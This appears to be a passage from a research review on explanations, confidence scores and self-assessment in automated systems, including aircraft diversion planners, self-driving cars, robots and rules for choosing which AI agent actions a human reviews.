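The evidence on acceptance is weaker. Pilots accepted 79% of recommendations when they saw only the recommendation, and between 73% and 95% with the fuller displays, depending on the risk. According to the paper's abstract, acceptance rose with the amount of explanation, but the effect was not statistically significant. The paper also contradicts itself about whether pilots accepted high-risk advice more or less often than low-risk advice. The counts for individual pilots suggest they accepted it less often. With the reasons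 on screen, seven of the twelve accepted every low-risk recommendation, but only two accepted every high-risk one.

Pilots believed the planner's estimate of a high risk but still searched for a better airport, even though the planner had already compared them all. They may have been weighing something the planner left out. In interviews, pilots said that the distance to the airport and whether it has services for their airline matter most in an emergency. The planner's main factors include distance but not airline services.

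### Efficient trust or lost vigilance

Checking less is efficient if the display shows pilots which recommendations need a check. The pilots had six aircraft to land and little time. When they saw the probability, they looked into other airports about twice as often for high-risk flights as for low-risk ones. Without it, they searched equally often for both, which wasted effort on flights that already had a good option.

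However, a bare number reduced checking as much as a full explanation did. Pilots who checked less after reading "There is a 95% chance of success" were trusting the planner, because the number gave them none of the evidence that a check would provide. An explanation that the runway is short and the crosswind strong gives some of that evidence. If the planner had used an old weather report and estimated a 95% chance of success at an airport that was now in fog, the error would have affected one of the flights that pilots checked least.

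The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations because the planner's advice was never wrong by its own standard. To do that, researchers would have to plant errors, especially ones that make a dangerous airport look safe, and count how many of those errors pilots catch with each display.

Suppose 10 of every 100 low-risk recommendations rest on faulty data, and checking always reveals the fault. Pilots who check 62% of recommendations at random will catch about six of the ten faulty ones. If they check only 31% at random, they will catch about three, which would be lost vigilance. If they instead check 62% of the faulty recommendations and 28% of the sound ones, they will still catch about six with about half as many checks, which would be efficient trust. There is some reason to expect lost vigilance, because the students who dispatched uninhabited vehicles did not reject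 more of the program's wrong advice when they could see its reasoning.

Designers could also make checking easier. Many pilots complained about the number of menus they had to open, and asked for the weather reports to stay on screen and for the charts to appear with the recommendation. Pilots may have checked less partly because checking was a nuisance.

### Aims, reasoning and expected outcome

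The displays in the NASA experiment follow a model of transparency that Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. It builds on Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person first perceives the separate elements of a situation, then understands what they mean together, and then predicts what will happen next. Chen and colleagues turned these into three levels of information that an automated system can give its operator:

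1. Its aims, meaning what it is doing or trying to do.
2. Its reasoning, meaning why it is doing that.
3. The expected outcome, meaning what the operator should expect to happen next.

For a diversion, the aim might be to land at a certain airport, the reasoning might be that it has the longest runway outside the storm, and the expected outcome might be a 55% chance of landing on the first attempt.

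In Endsley's theory, a person needs all three levels for the best awareness. Chen and colleagues treat the levels in their model as different kinds of information that an operator may or may not need. When time is short, the aim and the expected outcome may be enough, and reading the reasons could delay the decision. Most of the air traffic controllers interviewed about go-around alerts similarly wanted details only on request.

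The NASA results fit this idea fairly well, because showing pilots the expected outcome changed what they did, and adding the reasoning had little further effect. But no pilot saw the reasoning without the probability. The reasoning alone might also have led pilots to check less, or prompted them to look at the weather for themselves.

The reasons also did not make clear to one pilot how the planner worked. The pilot suggested a better way for it to make decisions, which was effectively the way it already made them.

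### Three ways to explain a score

A list of reasons can be built in several ways, and they answer different questions. Consider an invented airport where the chance of a go-around depends on two conditions:

| Conditions | Chance of a go-around |
|---|---|
| Neither | 5% |
| Strong crosswind only | 15% |
| Low cloud only | 25% |
| Both | 45% |

Tonight there is a strong crosswind and low cloud, so the risk is 45%. One explanation divides the extra 40 percentage points between the two conditions. A common method for this is SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations. It adds the conditions one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each one makes:

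> contribution of a factor = average change in the score when that factor is added, over all possible orders

Low cloud raises the risk by 20 points if it is added first (from 5% to 25%) and by 30 points if it is added after the crosswind (from 15% to 45%), so its contribution is the average, 25 points. The crosswind adds 10 or 20 points, so its contribution is 15. The two contributions add up to the 40-point rise from 5% to 45%.

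A contrast compares the present case with a similar one that has a lower risk. If another airport has the same crosswind but no low cloud, its risk is 15%, and the whole difference is due to the cloud. This would suit a pilot choosing between airports. In the NASA experiment, pilots looked into other airports for about three-quarters of the high-risk flights, and a comparison with the planner's second choice might have made that search unnecessary. The ship assistant's similar past cases can also serve as contrasts if the display includes some that ended well.

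The remaining method, called a counterfactual explanation, identifies a change that would lower the risk. If the cloud lifted, tonight's risk would fall from 45% to 15%, which could justify waiting if the aircraft has enough fuel. This 30-point drop is larger than the cloud's contribution of 25 points because the two conditions together add more risk than the sum of their separate effects. A display that lists contributions should therefore not imply that removing a factor would reduce the risk by the amount shown.

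### A worked example from Oxford

In *Assessing and Explaining Collision Risk in Dynamic Environments for Autonomous Driving Safety* (2021), Nahata, Omeiza and colleagues produced explanations of this kind for a self-driving car. They trained programs on recordings of real traffic to predict a risk score for each nearby vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian 1, 3 and 5 seconds ahead. Some were random forests and others were decision trees, which reach an answer through yes-or-no questions such as "Is the other vehicle slower than 5 metres per second?"

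A tree makes explanation fairly simple:

1. Follow the present case down the tree and record the answer to each question. These answers explain why the score is what it is.
2. Find the nearest end point that has the desired lower score.
3. Find the question at which the paths to the two end points separate. Reverse the answer to it, and add any further conditions on the new path. These are the changes that would lower the score.

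In one scene, the risk score for another vehicle was 0.4922 at a horizon of 1 second. The explanation listed three conditions: the other vehicle was moving at less than 5.2 metres per second (19 km/h), the self-driving car was standing still, and a "loom rate" was within a certain range. Loom rates measure how quickly the edges of the other vehicle move across the view from points on the car.

The program then calculated how to bring the score below 0.3. The main change was to raise the other vehicle's speed above 6.8 metres per second. When the researchers set it to 7 metres per second, the score fell to 0.2614, because the vehicle would have moved further ahead.

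At a horizon of 5 seconds, the score was 0.3853, and the suggested change was to move the car's own destination away from the other vehicle's path. This reduced the score to 0.2754. Such a suggestion is more useful to someone supervising the car, who can change its route but not another driver's speed. A designer could limit the suggestions to things the operator controls.

The explanation also shows that the score seems oddly high for a car standing still behind a vehicle that is moving away. Nahata and colleagues trained the programs on how close the two vehicles later came, not on whether they collided, so any close vehicle scores highly. Their simpler yes-or-no version counts anything that will be within 10 metres as high risk, which would include most of a queue at a traffic light. Like the escape-route score, 0.49 is therefore not the chance of a crash, and the reasons at least give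 an operator grounds for suspecting that.

For a random forest, the explanation describes only the tree whose prediction is the median. In the tests at 1 second, a forest accounted for 92% of the variation in the scores, while a decision tree trained by itself accounted for 51%. The forest is more accurate because it combines many trees, so the path through one tree may not explain well how the forest produced its prediction.

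The researchers wrote these explanations for engineers and did not test them on drivers, who would understand little from variables named "beta6" and "alpha6". Omeiza argues in a later doctoral thesis, *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (2022), that passengers need explanations they can easily understand, and that a heat map of where the software is "looking" would hardly prompt anyone to act quickly. The thesis includes a simulator study of 39 people, but it mainly examined how safe passengers felt.

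### Predicting what a self-driving car will do

An explanation should help a supervisor predict when the system will fail, and some evidence suggests that it can. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, modified the planning software of a car made by Motional. The original software generated possible paths, and a neural network scored each one by how closely it resembled human driving. The new version, CW-Net, first converts the network's internal values into probabilities for named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist", and then scores the paths using only those concepts. The display shows the same probabilities, so the operator sees information used in the decision rather than an explanation generated afterwards.

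On a private track, a safety driver saw the car stop repeatedly beside a traffic cone and blamed the cone. The display showed a rise in "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was there. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped at the same place.

In another test, the car stopped safely for a cyclist every time, but the displayed probability of "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed and began switching on the automation at lower speeds. Engineers later found that the planning software received no information about cyclists and had been choosing paths that would have hit the cyclist. A separate emergency system had been braking the car. Without the display, each safe stop would have given the driver more reason to trust software that couldn't take cyclists into account.

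The researchers then showed replays of the track tests to 9 Motional drivers and engineers and 30 members of the public. Before and after seeing the explanation, participants chose a reason for the car's behaviour and predicted what it would do if something changed. Eight of the 9 experts and 27 of the 30 others chose better reasons afterwards, and people whose reasons improved more also tended to improve more at predicting the car's behaviour.

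Some of that gain could have come from thinking about the same scene twice. An experiment in the paper's first version (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing 120 people in separate groups. Those who saw the concepts rated their agreement with the driver's mistaken first belief at 3.37 out of 7, compared with 5.46 for those who saw a generic explanation. However, rejecting a wrong belief after reading the right explanation is easier than predicting what the car will do next.

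The final study used recordings from public roads in Las Vegas and 100 online participants. According to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, the researchers analysed results from 99 of them and compared the concepts with information about speed and steering. The concepts made people more aware of the situation when something surprising happened and did not make them less aware otherwise. However, the participants only watched videos, and a person was driving the car in them. Nobody has yet shown that the display helps drivers take over in time or prevents crashes.

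The concepts can also be wrong about the road. On test data, CW-Net detected 77% of the concepts that applied, but only 23% of the concepts it reported were correct. A driver who sees "approaching stopped vehicle" learns what the software is responding to and can use that to predict braking, but should not conclude that a stopped vehicle is there.

Such a display would also help less often if the software rarely behaved strangely. Tomov (2026) explains in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that Motional used an older experimental planner with notable gaps. With a better planner, drivers might watch the concepts for hours before one mattered, and might stop looking.

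### Following advice more often without steering more safely

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, studied explanation in a simpler task. Students steered a simulated ship to avoid another, and a program called Caskade advised them to turn left, turn right or stay on course. The navigation rules they had learned generally favour turning right and passing behind the other ship. In an earlier experiment, students often rejected advice to turn left, even when turning left was the safer choice.

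The researchers therefore changed the program to consider the rules as well as safety and efficiency, and told 72 students that it did. When its advice to turn was correct, students followed it 72% of the time, compared with 66% in the earlier experiment. For left turns, the figure rose from 48% to 61%. But the paper's introduction gives the earlier figures as 71% overall and 63% for left turns, which would leave no real increase. Even if there was an increase, the explanation may not have caused it, because the figures come from two separate experiments and the program's method changed along with the instructions.

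It is also unclear whether the ships were any safer. According to the paper's abstract, performance improved, but according to its general discussion, the ships passed at about the same distance as before. Pharmer and colleagues suggest that Caskade was only slightly better than students working alone. If so, following it more often could not help much. The students followed its wrong advice 68% of the time, down from 85% in the earlier experiment but almost as often as they followed its correct advice.

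In a second experiment with 56 students, half also saw Caskade's confidence in each recommendation. This did not significantly change how often they followed the advice, how much they trusted it or how far apart the ships passed. Trust predicted behaviour poorly in both experiments. In the first, differences in trust accounted for only about 20% of the variation in how often students followed the advice.

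The confidence figures may have been part of the problem, because they varied much less than the program's reliability did:

| Confidence shown | Turn advice that was right | Advice followed (both groups) |
|---|---|---|
| 75–80% | 9 of 9 | 81% |
| 70–74% | 8 of 11 | 73% |
| 65–69% | 7 of 12 | 64% |

In this experiment, advice with a confidence figure of 68% was wrong about four times in ten and advice with a figure of 76% was never wrong, though a student would see little difference between the two figures. Students followed the advice less often when the problem was harder, and those who saw no confidence figures followed it about as often overall as those who did. Students received feedback after each trial and may have learned from it that Caskade made more mistakes when the two turns looked almost equally safe.

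Pharmer and colleagues suggest showing how far apart the ships would pass after each possible turn. The operator could then compare the two outcomes and see when the choice hardly matters.

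## Ground robots that report how well they expect to do

A robot's task can be risky because of outside conditions or because of faults in the robot's own preparation, such as an outdated map or a plan it had no time to finish. In *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) propose that robots rate these possible weaknesses in their preparation separately, a method they call factorized machine self-confidence. The resulting scores describe how well the robot is equipped for a task, and most of them are not probabilities of success.

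Their main example is a driverless truck that delivers doughnuts while a motorcycle gang tries to catch it and steal them. Roadside sensors help the truck locate the gang. A supervisor can't steer the truck but decides beforehand whether to approve or cancel each delivery. The truck would rate itself on five factors (the remedies in the last column are illustrations):

| Factor | Question | Working algorithm? | Possible remedy for a low score |
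|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Did the robot translate the user's wishes into the right task? | No | Restate the instructions |
| Model | Does its model of the world match reality? | Yes, during the task | Update the map or take control |
| Solver | Is its planning program good enough for this task? | Yes | Allow more computing time |
| Outcomes | Will its plan lead to acceptable results? | Yes | Cancel, or relax the deadline |
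| Past performance | How did this robot and similar ones do on similar tasks? | No | Look into earlier failures |

### Outcome assessment

To rate the expected outcomes, the truck's software first needs a points system. In one version, the truck earns 1,000 points for arriving, and loses 100 for each time step on the road and 1,000 if the gang catches it. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. Simulate the planned delivery many times and add up the points from each run.
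2. Choose the lowest acceptable total. If it is zero, the truck must arrive within ten steps without being caught.
3. Calculate the average surplus above that total, counting runs that fall short as zero.
4. Calculate the average shortfall below it in the same way.

> outcome score = (average surplus − average shortfall) ÷ (average surplus + average shortfall)

The score runs from −1, when every run falls short, to +1, when none does. Suppose the truck arrives with 600 points in 60% of runs and gets caught in the other 40%, ending with −1,300. The average surplus is 360 and the average shortfall is 520, so the score is −160 ÷ 880, or about −0.18. The score is negative even though the truck will probably arrive, because it loses so many points when it gets caught.

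Very different risks can produce the same score, as Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge. An even chance of gaining 25 points or losing 5 gives a score of 0.67, and so does a 99% chance of gaining 5 points with a 1% chance of losing 99. A supervisor who must avoid a large loss needs to know which of these applies.

If only success or failure matters, a simpler version subtracts the share of failed runs from the share of successful ones. The truck's score is then 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which the formula for the ship assistant's confidence measure converts to a 60% success rate. Designers can check such probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). A lower Brier score means more accurate predictions, so a truck that was captured on every run would still have a perfect score if it had predicted each capture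 with certainty.

### Solver quality

Finding the best plan means considering every combination of truck and gang positions, which takes too long on a large road network, so the truck uses a quicker program that looks a limited number of moves ahead. The solver score compares this program's results with those of a slower, trusted one.

Running the trusted program before every delivery would defeat the purpose, so a neural network predicts its results from features of the road network and the task. Israelsen and colleagues trained theirs on 341 randomly generated networks. The software then measures how much the two programs' results differ, using the Hellinger distance:

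> distance² = 1 − sum of √(p × q) over all possible results

Here p and q are the shares of runs in which each program gets a particular result. If the trusted program delivers the doughnuts in 80% of runs and the quick one in 50%, the sum is √(0.8 × 0.5) + √(0.2 × 0.5), or about 0.949. The distance is √(1 − 0.949), or about 0.23, on a scale from 0 for identical results to 1 for results that never overlap.

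The distance doesn't show which program is better or whether the difference matters. If one program always earns 1 point and the other always earns 2, their results never overlap, but the difference is trivial when other deliveries earn anywhere from −1,000 to 1,000. The software therefore adjusts for both. The final score runs from 0 to 2, and 1 means that the quick program is as good as the trusted one. (The formula printed for this last step gives the better program the lower score, which contradicts the paper's own results.)

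On a network with 13 junctions, programs that looked six or more moves ahead did about as well as the trusted program, which looked nine ahead. But on a network with 45 junctions, programs that looked seven or ten moves ahead did much worse than a trusted program that looked 25 ahead. A supervisor who had watched the truck succeed on a small network could easily have overestimated how well it would do on a larger one.

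### When the model is wrong

If the truck's map leaves out a roadblock, every simulated delivery may succeed, producing a high outcome score. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) describes a way to detect such errors once a robot is moving. Each second, the software compares the robot's position with the position its model predicted and calculates the probability of a deviation at least that large. Suppose the model predicts that the robot will be 6 metres along its route, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, but the robot has reached only 4 metres. The probability of being at least 2 metres off is about 5%, which suggests that the model has missed something.

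In tests, a real wheeled robot drove about 4 metres across a laboratory. The score averaged 0.91 when the model included the sandbags on the route, 0.60 when it left them out and 0.26 when an unexpected box blocked the way.

*Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, by Cao, Gautam and colleagues, instead describes a robot that tracks whether its designers' assumptions still hold. Israelsen and colleagues object that a complex robot depends on too many assumptions to list, and that a broken assumption doesn't always cause failure. For example, the truck might still arrive if the gang's motorcycles broke down.

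The other two factors are harder to calculate. Software can partly check whether a robot's points system matches what a user prefers, but Israelsen and colleagues know of no method for checking whether the robot's description of the task includes everything the user cares about. The past performance factor would use records from this robot and others, somewhat like the ship assistant's use of similar cases, but the researchers only sketch how that might work.

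### Why one combined score can mislead

Israelsen and colleagues simulated the truck on an easy network with several escape routes. When they stopped the planning program early, every simulated run lost points and the outcome score fell to −1, the lowest score. A network where the gang is certain to catch the truck gets the same score. The supervisor should cancel the delivery on the impossible network, but on the easy one the truck only needs more time to plan. The outcome score doesn't distinguish these cases, but a low solver score beside it would point to the unfinished plan.

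Averaging the factor scores could hide a serious problem, because four good scores would offset one terrible one. Israelsen and colleagues suggest showing all the scores or reporting the worst. Reporting the worst is safer than averaging, but the supervisor still needs to know which factor scored worst.

The factors also depend on one another. The outcome score comes from simulating the robot's plan in the robot's model, so the quality of both limits its accuracy. A display that shows a high outcome score should therefore show the solver and model scores next to it.

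### Approving deliveries and driving around craters

Israelsen and colleagues summarize an experiment in which 255 people recruited online approved or cancelled the truck's deliveries. Some saw the outcome score in words, some the solver score, some both and some neither. Participants earned money for successful deliveries, lost a lot if they approved one that ended in capture and lost a little if they cancelled. Those who saw both scores completed significantly more deliveries on average than the other groups, and their trust was slightly higher. This is direct evidence that showing a second score can help, at least when the operator only decides whether to go ahead.

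In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) had 155 online participants guide a simulated robot across a grid with hidden craters, which ended the task, and debris, which disrupted the robot's automatic steering. Participants could let the robot drive, drive it themselves or abort. They started each task with a bonus of 5 points and lost all 5 for failing, 3 for aborting and 0.1 for each manual move, so they lost as many points for thirty manual moves as for aborting.

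Before some tasks, the robot reported its outcome score in words, from "very bad" to "very good" confidence. For some participants the software calculated the score from 100 simulations, and for others it picked a label at random. Participants failed significantly less often with calculated reports than with no report. They also aborted tasks more often, so some of the avoided failures may have been tasks they gave up on. The statistical test treated tasks as independent even though each participant did several, so the result looks more certain than it is.

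Trust ratings rose slightly with calculated reports, but not significantly. Behaviour changed much more clearly. People left more of the driving to the robot when it reported that it would do well, and drove more themselves when it reported that it would do badly. They tended to do this whether or not the report was accurate. If the robot's map is outdated, its report could therefore lead the operator to hand over control where the robot is likely to do badly.

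### The 2025 study of machine self-assessment

*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the accuracy of a machine's self-assessment matters. The task was labelling pictures of animals and vehicles, not driving a robot. The 16 participants were engineers and scientists at HRL Laboratories, an American research company, and all had experience with AI.

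Each participant worked with two image classifiers, each right 80% of the time. One based its confidence on the probability it assigned to its chosen label, a figure that often stays high when the label is wrong. The other used a separate neural network trained to predict whether the label was correct. For each of 50 images, the classifier indicated whether it needed help, and the participant had five seconds to decide whether to step in. Participants saw the classifier's label and confidence only after deciding, and then rated their trust.

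The study had two rounds with eight people each. The first round gave these averages, where leaving the classifier alone counts as accepting its label:

| | Label probability | Trained self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary interventions (40 correct labels) | 9.4 | 4.1 |
| Errors let through (10 wrong labels) | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Correct acceptance | 77% | 90% |
| Correct rejection | 53% | 76% |
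| Team accuracy | 90% | 95% |

Participants trusted the classifier with trained self-assessment about 34% more than the other classifier in the first round and 52% more in the second, although both made the same number of mistakes. The extra trust seems justified, because participants could depend on the classifier with trained self-assessment to ask for help at the right times.

Correct acceptance and correct rejection both improved, unlike with the confidence labels on vehicle advice. This is probably because these participants had to decide before seeing the classifier's answer, so the request for help was their best clue to whether it would be wrong. The students dispatching vehicles, by contrast, could check the advice themselves.

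Every participant received requests for help from both classifiers, so the study shows that accurate self-assessment is better than poor self-assessment, but not whether it is better than none. The system also adjusted its requests to each person. In the first round, it asked less readily after someone ignored a request and more readily after someone stepped in unasked. In the second round, it used a prediction of the person's trust. The system made these adjustments with both classifiers, so the experiment can't show whether they helped.

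Participants had no other tasks and reviewed every answer. Warmsley and colleagues expect similar results in more complex work but have not tested this. A supervisor busy with other tasks might value well-timed requests more, or might miss them.

### Continuous displays and warnings about overtrust

Operators may stop looking at scores that a robot shows all the time, or fail to act on them. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, tested an additional warning that appears only when a person seems to trust the automation too much.

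Participants flew a simulated drone along a road to look for potholes. At each checkpoint, they could use the drone's automatic inspection or examine a photograph themselves. The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time in good weather but only 50% in a storm, and an indicator always showed its current reliability. Participants who examined the photographs themselves were right more than 80% of the time, in both good weather and storms.

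The software inferred overtrust from behaviour. It gave a warning if someone chose automatic inspection when manual inspection was more accurate, and had also done so at one or both of the previous two checkpoints. Different groups received different warnings:

| Warning | Manual inspections, good weather | Manual inspections, storm | Accuracy in the storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
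| Red triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Cartoon drone | 20% | 37% | 62% |

Without a warning, people barely changed their behaviour, although they could see the storm and the falling reliability figure. The written message, "This choice might not be a good idea", worked best. People who saw it chose manual inspection significantly more often than those with no warning and were significantly better at telling damaged road from sound road. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

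The message may have worked best because it referred to the person's choice, while the triangle and the tone only signalled that something was wrong. All the groups had the reliability indicator, so the experiment shows the value of adding a warning to a continuous display, but not of replacing the display with a warning. The analysis covered only 116 of the 194 participants because the other 78 flew off course and did not finish.

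Some participants may have chosen the automatic inspection to save time, knowing it would make more errors, rather than because they overtrusted it. It was about five seconds faster than a manual inspection, and they had a time limit. The software also has to determine whether the person or the machine is more accurate at that moment. The researchers could assume this because they controlled the drone's reliability, but a working robot would have to estimate it. If the estimate were wrong, the warning would steer people towards the less accurate choice.

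Okamura and Yamada's method can also detect undertrust, when someone does a task manually that the machine would do better, but they did not test this. Later work has tried to address both overtrust and undertrust. Warmsley and colleagues describe a method by Fukuchi and Yamada (2023) that predicts whether a person will rely on the machine with and without a confidence cue, and shows the cue only when it is likely to improve the decision. The method reduced the number of cues while still avoiding too much or too little reliance. Akash and colleagues (2020) modelled both trust and workload to choose how much information a car should show drivers who must watch the road, because constantly monitoring a display adds to their workload.

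### New reports when the situation changes

The robot's situation can also determine when to show a new report. Conlon and colleagues' 2024 system used the model score as the trigger. When the robot's position became too unlikely under its model, the software ran new simulations and reported a new outcome score. Checking the position took about 0.003 seconds in their simulations, while recalculating the outcome score took 46 seconds on average. A more sensitive trigger kept the reported scores more accurate but used more computing time.

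In ten demonstrations with the real robot, a box blocked its path. The robot stopped, recalculated and reported "very bad confidence" in reaching its goal within 100 seconds. The supervisor steered it around the box and handed back control. The robot then reported "very good confidence" and finished the route. The supervisor was the paper's first author, who knew what the report meant and what to do. The robot had already stopped when the first report came, so an ordinary "path blocked" message would have been enough to prompt the supervisor to step in. The new score was probably more useful after the detour, when the supervisor had to decide whether the robot could safely continue alone.

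*Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* describes a similar use of outcome assessment on an uncrewed surveillance aircraft, where it detected changes in the aircraft's ability to achieve its mission. For aircraft and other fast vehicles, a 46-second recalculation could take longer than the time left to act. The display would then need to show immediately that the old score is out of date, and show the new one when it is ready.

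## Deciding which actions of AI agents a person should review

A company may have AI agents working on thousands of cases a day. These agents are programs, usually built on a language model, that carry out a task in several steps by reading documents, updating records or sending messages. Nobody has time to check every step, so the company needs a rule for choosing which ones a person reviews.

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a system at the Chinese company Alibaba in which an AI agent handled routine customer-service chats and a human worker remained responsible for each one. Because the workers couldn't watch every chat, an algorithm tracked the agent's work and passed chats with a raised risk of failure to a worker, who took over and finished them. Workers could also take over a chat on their own judgment.

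Three other papers from 2026 base the choice on the number of past records of a step, the agent's stated confidence, and the pattern of its steps so far. All three tested their methods on stored data, without human reviewers.

### Counting how often people took the same step

*The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, 2026) starts from a company's records of how people and existing software have done the work. Its example is a multinational's purchasing log, with 251,734 cases and about 1.6 million recorded steps.

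They describe each moment in a case as a state, which combines the latest step, the type of item, whether the invoice has to match a delivery record, the purchase value, and whether a person or a program did the step. For each state s and next action a, they count how often a followed s in the past records, N(s, a). If a state occurred 1,000 times and "record invoice" came next 640 times, N(s, a) is 640.

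The next calculation shows how much of the work has too few records behind it. The company chooses a minimum count, τ, and adds up all the steps that fall below it:

> blind mass = steps whose state and action have fewer than τ records ÷ all steps

| Minimum number of records | Blind mass |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.7% |
| 200 | 4.6% |
| 1,000 | 12.5% |

The minimum number of records to require depends on how much risk the company can accept. By the surgeons' rule for small counts, if 50 records contain no bad outcome, the true risk could still be as high as 6%. With 1,000 such records, it could be as high as 0.3%. A company that needs the 0.3% limit would have too few records for one step in eight.

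The result also depends on how finely the states are divided. If a state is only the latest step, there are 42 states, and 3.2% of the work is in states with fewer than 1,000 records. If a state includes all the details, there are 668 states, and the share rises to 12.5%. The coarser description gives more records per state partly because it groups cheap purchases with expensive ones, much as a poor distance measure groups ship states that have different risks.

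Pal and Bhattacharya calculate the blind mass from the same log that supplies the counts, so an action that nobody has taken adds nothing to it. The blind mass could therefore underestimate how much unprecedented work an agent does if the agent invents new steps.

A more basic limitation is that N(s, a) counts how often an action was taken but not how often it ended badly. Four thousand records of lifting a block on a payment could include 400 wrong payments. To calculate a negative-outcome rate, the company would have to link each step to what followed, such as a refund or a correction. Without that link, a reviewer could see only that a step is unusual, for example "this action followed in 40 of 1,000 similar states".

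### Three reasons to pass a case to a person

Pal and Bhattacharya's rule sends a decision to a person if any of these conditions holds:

- The state has too few past records (fewer than 50 in their tests).
- The next step is too hard to predict from the records.
- The purchases in that state have too high an average value.

They measure unpredictability with entropy, where p is the share of past cases in which each action came next:

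> entropy = −sum of p × log₂(p) over all possible actions

If the same action always follows a state, the entropy is 0 bits. Two equally common actions give 1 bit and four give 2 bits. Changes to the approval of certain high-value purchases had an entropy of 3.07 bits, so the next action was about as unpredictable as a choice among eight equally common actions. The log already contained 1,379 records of that state, so more data would not make the decision routine.

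The value test uses a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1, with a limit of 0.6. If the highest average value in any state were $1 million, the limit would be about $4,000, but a manager who read 0.6 as 60% of the maximum would think it was $600,000. Value is only a rough guide to the harm a mistake could do. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cared about whether an action could be undone. For example, a company can often recover a duplicate payment but not a confidential file sent to the wrong person.

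The rule counts records of the state, not of the action the agent is about to take. This makes little difference for Pal and Bhattacharya's simulated agent, which always takes the most common action. But a language model might choose an action with only two records in a state that has 5,000, and the rule would let it through without review.

The researchers built the simulated agent from the earliest 80% of cases and tested it on the rest:

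| Entropy limit | Human decisions per case | Agent's steps that matched the log | Cases with no mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 bits | 3.02 | 68% | 56% |
| 2 bits | 2.26 | 64% | 50% |
| 2.25 bits | 1.90 | 62% | 45% |

The last column assumes that people always decide correctly. Even so, with people making about three of the five or six decisions in an average case, the agent departed from the log in 44% of cases. Some of those departures may have been harmless, because any step that differed from the recorded one counted as wrong. The simulated agent also read no documents, so a language model might do better.

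Even if people review only a small share of steps, they can still be involved in most cases. In the full log, an entropy limit of 1.5 bits would let an agent take 53% of the steps alone, but it would complete only 7% of cases without a person.

### Reviewing the answers with the lowest confidence

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the agent's stated confidence instead. The researchers tested 16 agents on 750 audits of hospital records. In an audit, the agent might have to determine whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It searches the record, answers "yes", "no" or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", and gives its confidence as a percentage. If the confidence is below a threshold, the answer goes to a clinician.

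A higher threshold means more reviews. The overall success rate is then:

> overall success = share accepted × success rate of accepted answers + share reviewed × success rate of reviewers

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.5% and 72.8%. But to qualify for a target of 76%, Sonnet 5 needed review of 29.6% of its answers, while GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2%. Sonnet 5's confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. About 84% of the answers accepted at Sonnet 5's threshold were right. If reviewers are right 90% of the time, overall success is 0.704 × 0.84 + 0.296 × 0.90, or about 86%.

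That is well above 76% because the researchers built in a margin. They chose each threshold on half the cases, aiming for 81%, and tested it on the other half. An agent qualified only if the lower end of the plausible range for its success rate was at least 76%. The agent GLM-5.2 scored 76.2% with review of only 10.9% of its answers, but it did not qualify because its true success rate could plausibly have been as low as 72.5%.

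Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers had a 90% success rate however difficult the case was, and did not ask clinicians to review the answers. When they lowered the assumed rate to 80%, nine of the 16 agents could meet the 76% target only if people reviewed every answer.

### Why the number of reviews can jump

A confidence threshold can't separate answers with the same stated confidence. Suppose an agent states 100% confidence in 66 of 100 answers, 95% in 20 and 90% in 14. A company using a threshold can review none of them, the lowest 14, the lowest 34 or all 100. If it wants to review slightly more than 34, it has to review all 100.

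Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five different confidence values across the 750 cases. People had to review 33.6% of its answers to meet a target of 71%, but all of them to meet a target of 76%. GPT-5.4-mini used 36 values, and the share of its answers that people had to review rose from 29.1% to 49.1% between the same two targets.

The jump to 100% was also partly due to caution. In the second half of the cases, Gemini-3.1-Pro with 33.6% review had an overall success rate of 83.8% (lower limit 80.8%), which would have been enough for the 76% target. But the researchers had to choose the threshold from the first half, where that option fell short of 81%.

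A company could avoid the jump by reviewing a random share of the tied answers, though random reviews would find fewer errors than well-targeted ones. It could also use a second signal, such as the type of answer, to choose which of the tied answers to review.

### The same confidence for very different success rates

Across all 16 agents, success depended heavily on the type of verdict, while average confidence barely changed:

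| Agent's verdict | Right | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 85.6% | 89.4% |
| No | 65.7% | 89.1% |
| Indeterminate, lack of data | 54.4% | 83.9% |
| Indeterminate, medically ambiguous | 33.6% | 79.7% |

A clinician who saw "80% confident" beside a "medically ambiguous" verdict would probably expect it to be right, but agents were right in about a third of past verdicts of this type. Showing the clinician that rate would be more useful. The confidence still helps to rank answers within each type, so a review system could use both.

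Chatrath and colleagues also tried sending every indeterminate verdict to a person, along with any "yes" or "no" below a confidence threshold. This lowered the average share of answers reviewed, across a range of targets, from 53.0% to 48.9%, although they had expected it to waste reviewers' time. For Gemini-3.1-Pro at the 76% target, the share fell from 100% to 52.8%. The rule worked because indeterminate verdicts were unreliable in these audits, which may not be true of other work.

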